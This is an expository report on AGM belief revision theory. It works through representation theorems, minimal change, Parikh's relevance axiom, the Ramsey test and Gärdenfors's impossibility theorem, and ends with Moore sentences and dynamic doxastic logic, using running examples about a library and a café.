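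Representation theorems add to this case. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had several constructions that fitted the AGM postulates, based on selecting among subsets of a belief set, on orderings of beliefs, and on orderings of possible worlds. These different starting points lead to the same operations, which suggests that the postulates describe more than the intuitions of one author. It does not show that the operations are rational, because the constructions share assumptions, such as that the beliefs to be revised form a logically closed set.

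Postulates can also expose a missing part of a scenario. When Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed postulates for repeated revision in 1994, Michael Freund and Lehmann proved that one of them was inconsistent with AGM, although Darwiche and Pearl had described a method that seemed to satisfy both AGM and their own postulates. Friedman and Halpern explain that both sides could be right, because the postulate conflicts with AGM if revision operates on belief sets but not if it operates on richer belief states. Without exact postulates, no one could have proved the inconsistency, and the ambiguity about what revision operates on might have gone unnoticed.

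Friedman and Halpern themselves grant that postulates provide "insight and guidance". They also describe a scenario in which the agent treats its observations as knowledge, and use nine postulates to characterise revision in it.

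## Choosing what represents the belief state

Friedman and Halpern observed that an agent who obeys the postulates acts as though it ordered its beliefs or possible worlds. Representation theorems make this exact by matching the postulates to explicit constructions. The standard constructions choose among subsets of K, among sentences, or among worlds.

### Choosing among remainders

Partial meet contraction is the construction in the 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. An agent that gives up p looks at the largest parts of K that do not imply p. These are the remainders, and K⊥p is the set of all of them. A subset of K is a remainder if it does not imply p but would do so if any further sentence of K were in it. There is usually more than one, so the agent needs a selection function, γ, which picks out one or more remainders as the best. The agent keeps whatever the selected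 remainders have in common:

K÷p = ⋂γ(K⊥p)

If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders and K stays as it is.

Take again the person who believes that the library is open (p) and that the café next door is open (q), and who then learns that they are not both open. The belief set K = Cn(p, q) holds in one world. To make room for the news, the person contracts K by p∧q, and each remainder adds exactly one of the worlds in which p∧q is false:

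- Cn(p) adds the world in which only the library is open.
- Cn(q) adds the world in which only the café is open.
- Cn(p↔q) adds the world in which both are closed.

Someone who selects only Cn(p) and then adds the news ends up with Cn(p, ¬q). Someone who selects both Cn(p) and Cn(q) keeps only what they share, Cn(p∨q), and after adding the news concludes that exactly one of the two is open.

The extreme policies are to always select a single remainder (maxichoice contraction) or to select all of them (full meet contraction). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the properties of both "highly unrealistic". When an input contradicts K, revision based on maxichoice contraction leaves the agent with an opinion on everything, while revision based on full meet contraction leaves it with only the input.

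A contraction satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when it comes from some selection function γ. It satisfies the supplementary postulates as well exactly when it comes from a γ that always selects the remainders that are at least as good as all the others under some transitive relation.

### Ordering sentences by entrenchment

Gärdenfors and Makinson's 1988 construction orders sentences by entrenchment. In this ordering, p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p, and p < q means that q is more entrenched than p. The ordering must meet five conditions.

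| Condition | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | It is an ordering. |
| Dominance | If q follows from p, then p ≤ q | The agent cannot give up q and keep p. |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q | To give up p∧q, the agent has to give up p or q. |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, p is not in K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | Sentences the agent does not believe come lowest. |
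| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths are immune. |

Dominance and Conjunctiveness make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. To revise by a consistent input p, the agent keeps the sentences that are more entrenched than ¬p, adds p and draws the consequences:

K∗p = Cn({q : ¬p < q} ∪ {p})

In *Belief Revision I*, Huber (2014) gives the example of Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and who thinks forecasts are always reliable. Her belief in forecasts is the most entrenched and her belief about Wednesday the least. On Monday she learns that the forecast predicts rain for both days. She can't keep both her belief in forecasts and her belief about Wednesday, so she gives up the latter and expects rain on both days.

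### Ordering worlds

Adam Grove's construction, also from 1988, uses a system of spheres, which are nested sets of worlds with [K] as the smallest. To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a world in which p is true, then believes whatever holds in all the p-worlds in that sphere. Grove requires that there be a smallest such sphere for every consistent p. The spheres can also be described as a ranking of worlds by plausibility, with the worlds in [K] ranked most plausible, so that [K∗p] consists of the most plausible worlds in which p is true.

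| Construction | What has to be ordered | Postulates it matches exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Partial meet with any selection function | Nothing | The six basic ones |
| Partial meet with a transitive relation | Remainders | All eight |
| Entrenchment | Sentences | All eight |
| Spheres, or a ranking | Worlds | All eight |

The three constructions that match all eight postulates produce the same revisions, and one can translate between their orderings. For example, a belief is more entrenched when the worlds in which it is false are less plausible. *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) sets out the translations in full.

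### A revision on four worlds

A ranking may also use numbers. In the version Friedman and Halpern describe, based on work by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, a world of rank 0 is unsurprising, one of rank 1 is somewhat surprising, and so on up to ∞ for worlds the agent considers impossible. Suppose Lena is surer about the library and Carl is surer about the café.

| World | Lena's rank | Carl's rank |
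|---|---|---|
| Both open | 0 | 0 |
| Only the library open | 1 | 2 |
| Only the café open | 2 | 1 |
| Both closed | 3 | 3 |

Each of them believes what holds in every world of rank 0, so both have the belief set Cn(p, q). The firmness of a belief is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is false. Lena believes with firmness 2 that the library is open, with firmness 1 that the café is open, and with firmness 3 that at least one of them is open.

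Now both learn that the library and the café are not both open, which rules out the first row. Lena's most plausible remaining world has only the library open, so she ends with Cn(p, ¬q), while Carl ends with Cn(q, ¬p). The entrenchment recipe gives Lena the same result. The negation of the input is p∧q, which she believes with firmness 1. She keeps everything she believes more firmly than that, which includes p but not q. Together, p and the input imply ¬q.

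Friedman and Halpern use this case to show that K and the input do not determine the result. They give the two outcomes as the consequences of p alone and of q alone, but Success requires the agent to believe the input as well, so the full results are the ones above.

Someone else with the same K might suspect that any closure would be due to a public holiday, and so give the last world rank 1 and the two middle worlds rank 2. They would then conclude that both places are closed. Three worlds remain after the input, and each of their seven non-empty subsets is a possible response.

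A single revision uses only the order of the ranks, but the sizes of the gaps between them can matter when the agent has to combine or revise rankings later. *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief* (Rott 1999) leaves numbers out on the grounds that it is hard to say where they come from and what would justify them.

### Recovering the ordering from the revisions

The theorems also work in the other direction. From an agent's revisions, we can reconstruct an ordering that would produce them, much as economists infer a person's preferences from their choices. If there are finitely many worlds, then for any two of them, w and v, some sentence is true in exactly those two. If w is still possible after the agent revises by that sentence, w counts as at least as plausible as v.

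By Success and Consistency, at least one of the two worlds remains possible, so the agent's responses rank every pair. Inclusion and Vacuity put the worlds in [K] at the bottom. Superexpansion and Subexpansion make the ranking transitive. To see what they exclude, imagine someone who believes that the library and the café are both open and who would respond as follows:

- On learning that exactly one is open, they would conclude that it is the library.
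- On learning that the library is closed, they would go on believing that the café is open.
- On learning that the café is closed, they would conclude that the library is closed too.

The six basic postulates allow all of this. But the responses form a cycle, with "only the library" ranked ahead of "only the café", "only the café" ahead of "both closed", and "both closed" ahead of "only the library". If this person learns only that at least one place is closed, no response satisfies the supplementary postulates. If they conclude that only the library is open, they would have to draw the same conclusion on learning that the café is closed, and they do not. Every other answer fails in a similar way.

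People disagree about how much is wrong with such a person. Rott thinks the supplementary postulates are what make AGM powerful and interesting, and points out that they practically imply that all of an agent's beliefs are comparable in entrenchment. The logician Rohit Parikh left them out of a list of AGM axioms because he saw no strong intuitive reason for them. The demand for comparability seems to me methodologically more doubtful than the demand for transitivity. If Lena had no idea how to compare the library with the café, a ranking would have to record a tie. A little extra evidence for one side would break a tie, but two beliefs that she cannot compare may remain incomparable even with that evidence. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026), which still calls AGM the "gold standard" in the area, investigates what happens to revision when weaker orderings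 replace the ranking.

### What the belief set leaves out

A representation theorem supplies a ranking for one belief set at a time. Friedman and Halpern note two consequences. First, an operation ∗ that applies to many belief sets corresponds to a family of rankings, one for each set, and the postulates do not connect these rankings. Second, revision returns a belief set without a ranking, so its result does not determine how to carry out the next revision.

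In Huber's example, Tuesday turns out to be sunny. Sophia now has to doubt either that the forecast predicted rain, since she may have misheard it, or that forecasts are always reliable. Her entrenchment ordering belonged to the beliefs she had before Monday, and AGM does not provide a new one. Gärdenfors and Rott concluded in 1995 that a theory should represent the agent in the same way before and after a revision, which they called the principle of categorical matching. To fit this principle, one can restate the postulates in terms of a belief state E and its belief set Bel(E). Success becomes p ∈ Bel(E∗p), and the others change in the same way, but the theory must still specify what E is.

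The option closest to the AGM notation is a belief set together with a fixed operator ∗. This can represent Lena and Carl, who have the same K but different operators. Rott finds it natural up to a point, because a person's beliefs may depend on which articles they read that morning, while their way of weighing beliefs against each other is more stable. But because ∗ is fixed, experience cannot change that weighing. Someone whose beliefs change many times and then return to K must respond to the next input as they would have at the start. If a theory gives this result for someone who has meanwhile learnt that the library's website is often out of date, its belief states contain too little. The model is also odd because ∗ is part of the belief state but revises only the belief set.

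A belief base records which beliefs the agent holds in their own right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe's base is {p, q}, where p is "the Liberal Party will support the steel subsidy" and q is "Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it". Bob's is {p, p↔q}, because he expects Smith to vote with her party. Both bases have the same consequences, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it, and Bob concludes that she won't.

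A defender of belief sets can reproduce this by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions, one favouring q over p↔q and the other the reverse. That gets the behaviour right, but the base also gives a reason for it. Bases can distinguish between inconsistent states too. {p, ¬p} and {q, ¬q} are different bases, although each has the whole language as its consequences, so an agent that uses a base can accept an input first and remove the contradiction afterwards. (Bases also behave differently from belief sets over Recovery.)

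With a belief base, the result of a revision depends on how the agent divides up its beliefs. If a database stores "the library is open" and "the café is open" as separate records, it can delete one and keep the other. If it stores them as a single record, it loses both. This is fine if the division reflects different sources, but a bad sign if it reflects only how someone typed the records in. A base also doesn't remove the need for an ordering. Lena and Carl could both have the base {p, q}, and on learning "not both" they would still have to choose what to give up. If an agent treats p and q alike and keeps only what the two remainders {p} and {q} have in common, it keeps neither. It also loses the belief that at least one place is open, which an agent working with belief sets could have kept.

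A ranking of worlds determines the belief set, how firmly each belief is held, and what the agent will believe after any input. The ranking can change even when the belief set doesn't, as when the agent becomes surer of something it already believes. How the ranking should change is a separate problem. A ranking also omits why each belief is held as firmly as it is. Suppose Lena believed what a neighbour told her about the library, then learns that the neighbour was guessing. Unless the language has sentences about what the neighbour said, the ranking doesn't show which ranks to alter.

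The remaining option is to keep every input. Friedman and Halpern interpret Daniel Lehmann's 1995 theory this way, with the belief state as the sequence of observations so far and a function Bel that assigns a belief set to each sequence. Revision is then trivial, because the agent only appends the new observation. Rott reaches a similar framework differently, by taking the belief state to be a function that assigns a belief set to every possible sequence of future inputs. If the present state is ∗ and a sequence Φ arrives, the next state is the function ∗′ with ∗′(Ψ) = ∗(Φ·Ψ), where Φ·Ψ is Φ followed by Ψ. This avoids the problem of an operator that is part of the state it revises.

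Histories can represent repetition, order and, if the inputs mention them, sources. But using a history as the belief state constrains revision very little, since almost any behaviour fits some function on sequences. The theory must therefore state conditions on that function. A history is also the wrong choice for an agent that forgets. A person may no longer remember who told them that the café opens on Sundays, and a theory that makes their next belief depend on who told them misdescribes how they revise.

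### Does AGM minimise change?

Many authors describe AGM as a theory of minimal change. A good test of that description is the operation that sets K∗p to K+p if p is compatible with K, and to Cn(p) if p contradicts K. In the second case, the agent throws away every old belief that doesn't follow from p.

This operation satisfies all eight postulates by Grove's theorem, because it is produced by a ranking with the worlds in [K] at rank 0 and all other worlds at rank 1. When an input contradicts K, every world in which the input is true has rank 1. These worlds are equally plausible, so the agent believes only what is true in all of them. Someone who believed a café was open and learned that it had closed would therefore lose unrelated beliefs, such as the name of their own street.

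Rott calls it a "pure myth" that principles of minimal change are the foundation of AGM. Inclusion and Vacuity limit change only when the input is compatible with K. The supplementary postulates relate the responses to different inputs to each other, rather than relating new beliefs to old ones.

Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, attacks two principles that he found repeated throughout the literature, including in his own work:

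1. When an agent accepts new information, it should change its old beliefs as little as possible.
2. When there are different ways to do so, it should give up the beliefs that are least entrenched.

Against the first, Rott proves that when an input p contradicts a consistent K, no two different results can be compared by the set of sentences on which they differ from K. Let K′ and K″ be different belief sets that are consistent and contain p, and let r be a sentence in K″ but not in K′. Since K contains ¬p, it also contains p→r. K″ keeps p→r, but K′ loses it, because p and p→r would give r. K″ also gains p∧r, which is in neither K nor K′. So each result changes something that the other leaves alone, and an agent that keeps more of K also adds more to it.

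Counting sentences instead does not help in the library case, because all seven possible results involve eight changes. With four worlds there are sixteen sentences, counting equivalent ones as one, and K = Cn(p, q) contains eight of them. Lena loses four of these and gains four others, while someone who ends up believing only "not both" loses seven and gains one.

The principle that the least entrenched belief should go has a different problem. Suppose Lena, with the ranks in the table above, learns that the library is closed. Her most plausible world is now the one in which only the café is open. Before this, she believed both of the following:

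- The café is open (firmness 1).
- If the café is open, so is the library (firmness 2).

Someone believes that the café is open and that if the café is open, the library is open. Together these imply that the library is open, so if she gives up that conclusion, she has to give up at least one of them. She keeps her belief about the café and gives up the conditional, although the conditional was more entrenched. In the standard contraction recipe, a belief r survives the loss of p if p∨r is more entrenched than p. Here p is "the library is open", which has firmness 2. "The library or the café is open" has firmness 3, so her belief about the café survives. The disjunction of p and the conditional is equivalent to the conditional, which has only firmness 2, so she gives up the conditional. As Rott notes, the principle of giving up the less entrenched belief does hold when the conjunction of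 the two beliefs is equivalent to the negation of the input, as when she believes p and q and learns "not both".

One of several replies Rott considers is that contraction, at least, can be minimal, since a contracted belief set is part of K and one can see which of two candidates is larger. But a larger contraction leads, once the input is added, to a result with more new beliefs as well as more old ones. Recovery does not help either, because full meet contraction satisfies it and, combined with the Levi identity, gives a revision that keeps only the consequences of the input whenever the input contradicts K.

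A better reply appeals to the representation theorems, which describe the agent as moving to the *closest* worlds in which the input is true. This change is minimal by the agent's own ordering of worlds, but the postulates fix only the innermost sphere of that ordering, [K]. The forgetful agent treats all worlds outside [K] as equally close, so it too moves to the closest worlds by its own ordering. Minimal change in this sense rules out inconsistent choices between inputs but places no limit on what the agent may lose. Rott adds that the theorems do not show that the ordering measures closeness to the old beliefs at all.

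If the agent minimises only losses and ignores additions, it must end with an opinion on everything. K contains ¬p, so it contains both p→r and p→¬r for every r. An agent that accepts p without taking a view on r has lost both conditionals, when it could have kept one. Rott shows that the result is the same if only the loss of *true* beliefs counts. He also considers minimising the change to the agent's ordering instead of its belief set, but rejects this because of what happens over several revisions.

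Rott's claim is about what the existing theories do, and the forgetful operation seems to establish it. He does not argue that people should be less conservative about their beliefs.

Whether "minimal change" has a definite meaning depends on what represents the belief state. Schulte's *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle* (2001) counts both additions and losses of beliefs as change. A revision is Pareto-minimal if no alternative reduces one without increasing the other. For belief sets, avoiding losses can require more additions, even when the input is compatible with K. For example, a cognitive scientist believes only that if SOAR, an AI system, is not intelligent, then no machine is, and she learns that SOAR is not intelligent. She can keep the conditional and add the belief that no machine is intelligent, or drop the conditional and add only what she learned. Both revisions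 are Pareto-minimal. Vacuity requires the first, so even Vacuity cannot be justified without a further reason to count losses as worse than additions.

Schulte shows that the conflict does not arise for belief bases. The agent adds only the input to its base and removes only as many items as consistency requires. With the base {p, q} and the input "not both", it must keep either p or q, because removing both would be more than consistency requires. A theorist can therefore require minimal change for bases, but whether the requirement is reasonable depends on how the base is divided into items. The requirement also forces an agent with no preference between p and q to choose one.

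### Parikh's relevance condition

Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, tries to rule out the forgetful operation while keeping belief sets. Suppose you believe only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, then meet Susan and find that she isn't beautiful. You should still believe that Barbara is rich, because that has nothing to do with Susan.

A belief set K splits if one can divide the atomic sentences of the language into separate groups and generate K from sentences that each use atoms from only one group. For example, Cn(p∧(q∨r)) splits into a part about p and a part about q and r. Parikh proves that every belief set has a unique finest splitting, in a finite language, and Kourousias and Makinson later extended this to infinite ones. His axiom P then requires an input about one part to leave the other parts alone:

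*If K = Cn(x, y), where x and y have no atoms in common, and p uses only atoms from the language of x, then K∗p = (Cn(x)∘p)+y, where ∘ is a revision operator for the language of x.*

The forgetful operation violates axiom P. If K = Cn(p, q) and the input is ¬q, it returns Cn(¬q), but the axiom requires the agent to keep p. Aravanis and colleagues report that the axiom is consistent with all eight AGM postulates, and that it has a weak reading, which lets the operator ∘ vary with the beliefs in the other part, and a strong reading, which does not. In *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, Kourousias and Makinson show how to modify AGM operations so that they satisfy Parikh's criterion. The criterion is also useful in practice, because a program that can identify which part an input concerns can leave the rest of a large belief set untouched. Almeida and Casals list relevance among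 the design criteria for practical systems.

The axiom protects only beliefs about subjects that the input does not concern. The agent may still forget everything it believed about the subject the input does concern, as the operator in Parikh's consistency proof does. For Lena and Carl, the axiom requires "both closed" to be less plausible than either "only the library open" or "only the café open". It does not order those two, so it permits Lena's response to "not both" as well as Carl's.

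It does exclude both the person who suspects a public holiday and Bob. Bob's belief set is Cn(p, q), which splits into p and q, so when he learns that the party will not support the subsidy, he must still believe that Smith will vote for it. His belief that she votes with her party makes no difference, because p↔q already follows from p and q. Parikh says that if you believed Barbara had made her money as Susan's agent, the two beliefs would be connected and you might have to reconsider Barbara's wealth. But if you are also sure that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, the two beliefs are unconnected under the formal definition. A belief that links two sentences prevents a splitting only while the agent is undecided about them.

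Parikh's discussion of vocabulary suggests a solution. A parent believes that two children, Vikram and Uma, are at the cinema together and not yet home. If the atoms are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", axiom P requires the parent to keep believing that Vikram is out after finding Uma at home. Parikh proposes replacing the first atom with "either both are home or neither is". The belief set is the same, but the parent now keeps the belief that the children are together and concludes that Vikram is home too. *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) gives an example of a belief set that splits only after translation into another vocabulary.

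So what the axiom requires depends on the choice of atoms, and a theory can't impose it for every choice, because the two choices give contradictory results about Vikram. Someone has to decide which sentences are basic, since the belief set doesn't specify this. Axiom P also poses a problem for theories of repeated revision, because a paper co-written by Williams proves that it is, in a strong sense, inconsistent with Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. A theorist who thinks Bob's response is rational could instead apply the idea of relevance to belief bases. Bob's base contains p↔q as a separate item, which connects the party to Ms Smith however sure he is about both.

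## Choosing the language: conditionals and beliefs about one's own beliefs

Lena and Carl share a belief set because their language cannot express the difference between them. Lena accepts "if the library and the café are not both open, the library is", and Carl accepts "if they are not both open, the café is". If K could contain such conditionals, they would have different belief sets, and K and the input might determine K∗p after all. Friedman and Halpern point out that conditionals express the strength of beliefs indirectly, by describing which beliefs the agent would keep. But the eight postulates suit plain factual sentences, and several of them fail when K also contains sentences about how the agent would revise its beliefs or about what it believes now.

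### The Ramsey test

The language already contains p→q, but this is a poor translation of "if p then q". It is true whenever p is false, so Lena, who believes that the library is open, also believes "the library is closed → r" for every sentence r. A better account goes back to a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which Robert Stalnaker and others developed. To decide whether to accept "if p then q", suppose that you learn p, and see whether you would then believe q. With ⇒ for this conditional, the Ramsey test is:

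p⇒q ∈ K exactly when q ∈ K∗p

In *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, Lindström illustrates the test with "if the butler did not do it, then the gardener did". Someone convinced of the butler's guilt can still accept this conditional, because accepting it depends on whom they would suspect if the butler turned out to be innocent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the conditional as "if p were the case, then q would be the case", on which the test gives odd results. A detective who knows that only the butler and the gardener had a key would blame the gardener on learning that the butler was innocent, but she need not think that the gardener would have done it if the butler had not. From here on, this report uses Lindström's reading of ⇒, for which the test is more plausible.

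For factual p and q, the conditionals p⇒q and p→q differ only if the agent believes ¬p. If the agent does not believe ¬p, Inclusion and Vacuity imply that K∗p = K+p, and q is in K+p exactly when p→q is in K.

### Gärdenfors's impossibility theorem

In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that the test conflicts with the revision postulates. The proof begins by showing that the test makes revision monotone:

*If K ⊆ H, then K∗p ⊆ H∗p.*

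If q is in K∗p, then by the test p⇒q is in K, so it is also in H. By the test again, q is in H∗p.

AGM revision does not normally behave like this. Someone with more beliefs has more that can conflict with the input, and may have to give up a conclusion that someone with fewer beliefs would draw. To derive a contradiction from this, let p be "the library is open", q "the café is open" and r "they are not both open" (¬(p∧q)). Let K₀ be the belief set of a newcomer to the town who does not rule out that both are open, that only the library is, or that only the café is.

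1. K₀+p does not contain p∧q, because the newcomer allows that only the library is open. So r is compatible with K₀+p, and by Vacuity (K₀+p)∗r still contains p.
2. In the same way, (K₀+q)∗r still contains q.
3. K₀+(p∧q) includes both K₀+p and K₀+q. By monotonicity, (K₀+(p∧q))∗r contains both p and q.
4. By Success, it also contains r. But p, q and ¬(p∧q) are inconsistent.
5. Since r is a consistent sentence, the Consistency postulate requires (K₀+(p∧q))∗r to be consistent, which is a contradiction.

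A newcomer who learns only that the library is open (p) accepts "if they are not both open (r), the library is", and one who learns only that the café is open (q) accepts "if they are not both open, the café is". A newcomer who learns both facts would have to accept both conditionals, and so, on hearing that one of the places is closed, would have to conclude that both are open. In the first two cases r is compatible with what the newcomer believes, so the conditionals amount to r→p and r→q. The newcomer who learns both facts still believes r→p and r→q, but only because they believe r is false, and that is no reason to accept either conditional.

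| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Conditionals can belong to a belief set | To state the test |
| The Ramsey test holds for every belief set | Monotonicity |
| A conditional has the same content in every belief set | Monotonicity, if it is to hold for what agents believe and not only for sentences |
| K₀+p, K₀+q and K₀+(p∧q) are belief sets, with ∗ defined for each | Steps 1 to 3 |
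| Vacuity, as applied to the factual beliefs p and q | Steps 1 and 2 |
| Success | Step 4 |
| Consistency | Step 5 |
| Some belief set K₀ leaves the three possibilities open | Steps 1 to 3 |

In the version of the theorem that Lindström discusses, Gärdenfors replaces the assumptions about K₀ and its expansions with the weaker assumption that there are three suitable belief sets, one of which includes the other two. The proof does not use Inclusion, Extensionality or the supplementary postulates, so one cannot avoid the result by doubting that an agent's beliefs are all comparable in strength. Gärdenfors concluded that one must give up either the test or the part of Vacuity that preserves old beliefs.

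### Ways out of the theorem

Rott rejected the Ramsey test in 1986. Rejecting it suits cases where conditionals describe the world, such as a causal link between storms and fallen trees. The agent can then learn a conditional, be wrong about it, and keep it when compatible facts come in, as with any other belief. The agent's dispositions to revise are separate from its belief in the conditional. But the theorist needs another account of when to accept a conditional, and K no longer records the difference between Lena and Carl.

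Levi kept the test but denied that conditionals belong in K, because he held them to be neither true nor false. On his view, K contains what the agent takes to be true, and a conditional expresses how the agent is prepared to change K. K ⊆ H then implies nothing about conditionals, so the derivation of monotonicity fails. The eight postulates can all be kept because they never apply to conditionals. Leitgeb's *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* studies a position of this kind, on which conditionals describe nothing and have only the inferential role that the test gives them. He constructs ranked models for such conditionals and determines which assumptions fail in three versions of Gärdenfors's theorem.

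Levi's solution leaves some ordinary cases unexplained. If a friend tells Lena "if the library is closed today, the café is too", she seems to have learnt something. But Success requires the revised belief set to contain the input, so a conditional that cannot belong to a belief set cannot be an input either. For the same reason, the test cannot be applied to a conditional whose "if" part is itself a conditional.

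A theorist who wants conditionals in K can instead restrict expansion by denying that K₀+p is always a belief set. K then describes both the world and the agent's ranking of worlds. Friedman and Halpern explain that the conditionals in K limit which rankings are compatible with it, and that the AGM postulates are not sound for the remaining rankings. Learning a fact can change the ranking, so the agent may have to drop some old conditionals and accept new ones. K₀+p keeps all the old conditionals, so it may not describe any ranking.

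This solution is consistent, as a construction from a ranking shows. K contains every factual sentence that is true in all worlds of rank 0, together with every conditional that passes the test. The test then holds by construction, and by Grove's theorem the factual part of K satisfies all eight postulates. But Inclusion and Vacuity cannot both hold for the whole language. If they did, K₀+p would equal K₀∗p, which is a belief set by Closure. The same would be true of the other two expansions, and the contradiction would return.

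Lindström has an example in which Vacuity seems wrong for conditionals. Someone accepts "if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak tree will still stand", then learns that termites have infested the tree. This is compatible with everything they believe, and they keep all their factual beliefs but give up the conditional. The example works only if the person expects no storm. If they had no opinion about the weather, they would accept the conditional exactly when they accepted the factual sentence "storm → the oak stands", and Vacuity would require them to keep that sentence even after learning about the termites. Many people would surely drop the conditional in that case too. They then have an objection to Vacuity for plain factual sentences, much like the one raised by Pollock and Gillies's case of the red light.

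Lindström's own solution is that a conditional sentence expresses different propositions in different belief states. Consider two speakers:

- One knows that the composer Bizet was French but not where Verdi came from, and accepts "if Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French".
- The other knows that Verdi was Italian but not where Bizet came from, and accepts "if Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Bizet was Italian".

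The case has the same structure as Gärdenfors's proof. Someone who knows both nationalities has no reason to accept both conditionals. Lindström defines A⇒B as true at a world w, relative to a belief state X, if B is true in all the A-worlds most similar to w, where X determines what counts as similar. A belief state is a set of propositions, and Vacuity applies to those propositions. The person who hears about the termites can reject the sentence "if there is a storm, the oak will stand" and still believe the proposition it used to express, because the sentence now expresses a different one.

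For sentences, the effect is the same as restricting expansion, since an agent who learns a compatible fact may have to give up a conditional she accepted. Lindström also explains why she gives it up, but the explanation depends on a scenario with two levels, propositions and the sentences that express them, and AGM has only sentences. The explanation also makes it harder to say what Lena and Carl disagree about, because each of their conditionals is partly about the speaker's own belief state.

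A theorist who wants to keep the eight postulates unchanged does best to follow Levi and restrict the language of K to factual sentences. A theorist who instead wants K to determine the next revision has to include conditionals in K and accept that Vacuity fails for them. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still no AGM-style operation is generally recognized as handling conditionals adequately.

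The encyclopedia also gives a case against Inclusion for contraction. If I give up my belief that the man in the next hotel room is totally deaf, I gain support for "if I practice the trumpet in the middle of the night, I will keep him awake", so I have gained a belief by giving one up. Strictly, the example works only if I also assume that he hears normally, since with no opinion about his hearing I would not conclude that the trumpet will keep him awake. Sentences about belief give a clearer case.

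### Believing that one believes

Let Bp mean that the agent believes p. Suppose that the agent knows what it does and does not believe, so that Bp is in K whenever p is, and ¬Bp is in K whenever p is not (as long as K is consistent). If the agent gives up p, it comes to believe ¬Bp, which it did not believe before, so Inclusion for contraction fails.

Vacuity for revision also fails. A self-aware agent with no opinion about p believes ¬Bp. When it learns p, Vacuity requires it to keep ¬Bp. But by Success it now believes p, so it also believes Bp, and its beliefs are inconsistent. This happens whenever such an agent learns anything it did not already believe. More generally, if K and H are belief sets of a self-aware agent, and H contains everything in K and some further sentence p, then H contains both ¬Bp and Bp and is inconsistent.

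The condition Rott called beyond controversy, that revising a consistent K by something already in it changes nothing, also fails if the language can express how strongly the agent believes things. Bₙp means that p is true in every world of rank n or less, so B₀p is ordinary belief and a larger n means firmer belief. If p is "the café is open", which Lena believes with firmness 1, then B₀p is true and B₁p is false.

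Now the owner of the café tells her that it is open. She already believed this, but she has become surer of it, so the sentence B₁("the café is open") may now be true. If it is, and she is right about her own beliefs, she stops believing that the sentence is false and starts believing that it is true. Her belief set has changed, although it already contained the input.

The proof that K∗p = K when p ∈ K used both Inclusion and Vacuity. Both fail here, because Inclusion rules out adding the new belief about strength and Vacuity rules out giving up the old one. Friedman and Halpern argue that even someone committed to minimal change should allow the strengths of beliefs to change when the agent observes something it expected. They therefore find it unsurprising that requiring K∗p = K when p ∈ K leads to results like Gärdenfors's in a language that can describe the agent's ordering, as a language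 with Ramsey conditionals can. After talking to the owner, for example, Lena may replace "if they are not both open, the library is" with Carl's conditional.

A defender can restrict the condition to factual sentences, and it is then as plausible as before. Lena's beliefs about the library and the café, for example, stay the same. But the restriction is part of the theory, and readers cannot infer it from "if p ∈ K, then K∗p = K" alone.

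### Moore sentences

Suppose a friend tells Lena, "The café is closed, and you don't believe that it is." This may well be true, and the friend may be completely reliable. If p stands for "the café is closed" and B for "Lena believes that", the sentence is p∧¬Bp. Philosophers call such sentences Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore.

Lena cannot consistently believe p ∧ ¬Bp. If she did, p would be true in every world of rank 0, so Bp would be true. But ¬Bp would also have to be true in those worlds, and at least one such world exists. The sentence is itself consistent, so after a revision by it, Success requires Lena to believe it and Consistency requires her beliefs to be consistent, and no operation on rankings can satisfy both postulates.

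Success fails here even though Lena trusts the friend and learns everything there is to learn. She now believes that the café is closed, and that she did not believe so until a moment ago. She cannot believe the original sentence, because accepting its first half makes its second half false. One could save Success by letting the revised belief set describe how things stood before the input arrived. Lena would then believe "the café is closed, and I did not believe it before". But the language cannot express this if B always refers to present belief. A scenario for beliefs about belief therefore has to specify which moment they concern.

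### Dynamic doxastic and dynamic epistemic logic

In AGM, the theorist writes "p ∈ K" to say that the agent believes p, but the agent's own language has no counterpart to this statement. Krister Segerberg, who introduced dynamic doxastic logic in the 1990s, complained that AGM "is a theory about theories". His language can express the agent's belief as the sentence Bp, and it also contains sentences about change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, [∗p]q means that q holds after revision by p, while [÷p]q and [+p]q mean that q holds after contraction by p and expansion by p, respectively.

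The formula [∗p]Bp then expresses Success for p, and [∗p]Bq expresses the right-hand side of the Ramsey test, that the agent would believe q after revising by p. If m is the Moore sentence p∧¬Bp, then [∗m]Bp can be true while [∗m]Bm is false, so Success can hold for some inputs and fail for others.

Dynamic epistemic logic is a similar family of systems, which researchers have mostly applied to several agents at once. The change they have studied most is the public announcement. In the simplest version, an announcement removes every world in which the announced sentence is false, and the logic then evaluates all sentences again in the remaining worlds. Suppose that Lena has no opinion about the café and someone announces m. The announcement removes the world in which the café is open. In the remaining world, m was true before the announcement but is false afterwards, because Lena now believes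 p. This is not a contradiction, because the logic evaluates m at two different moments.

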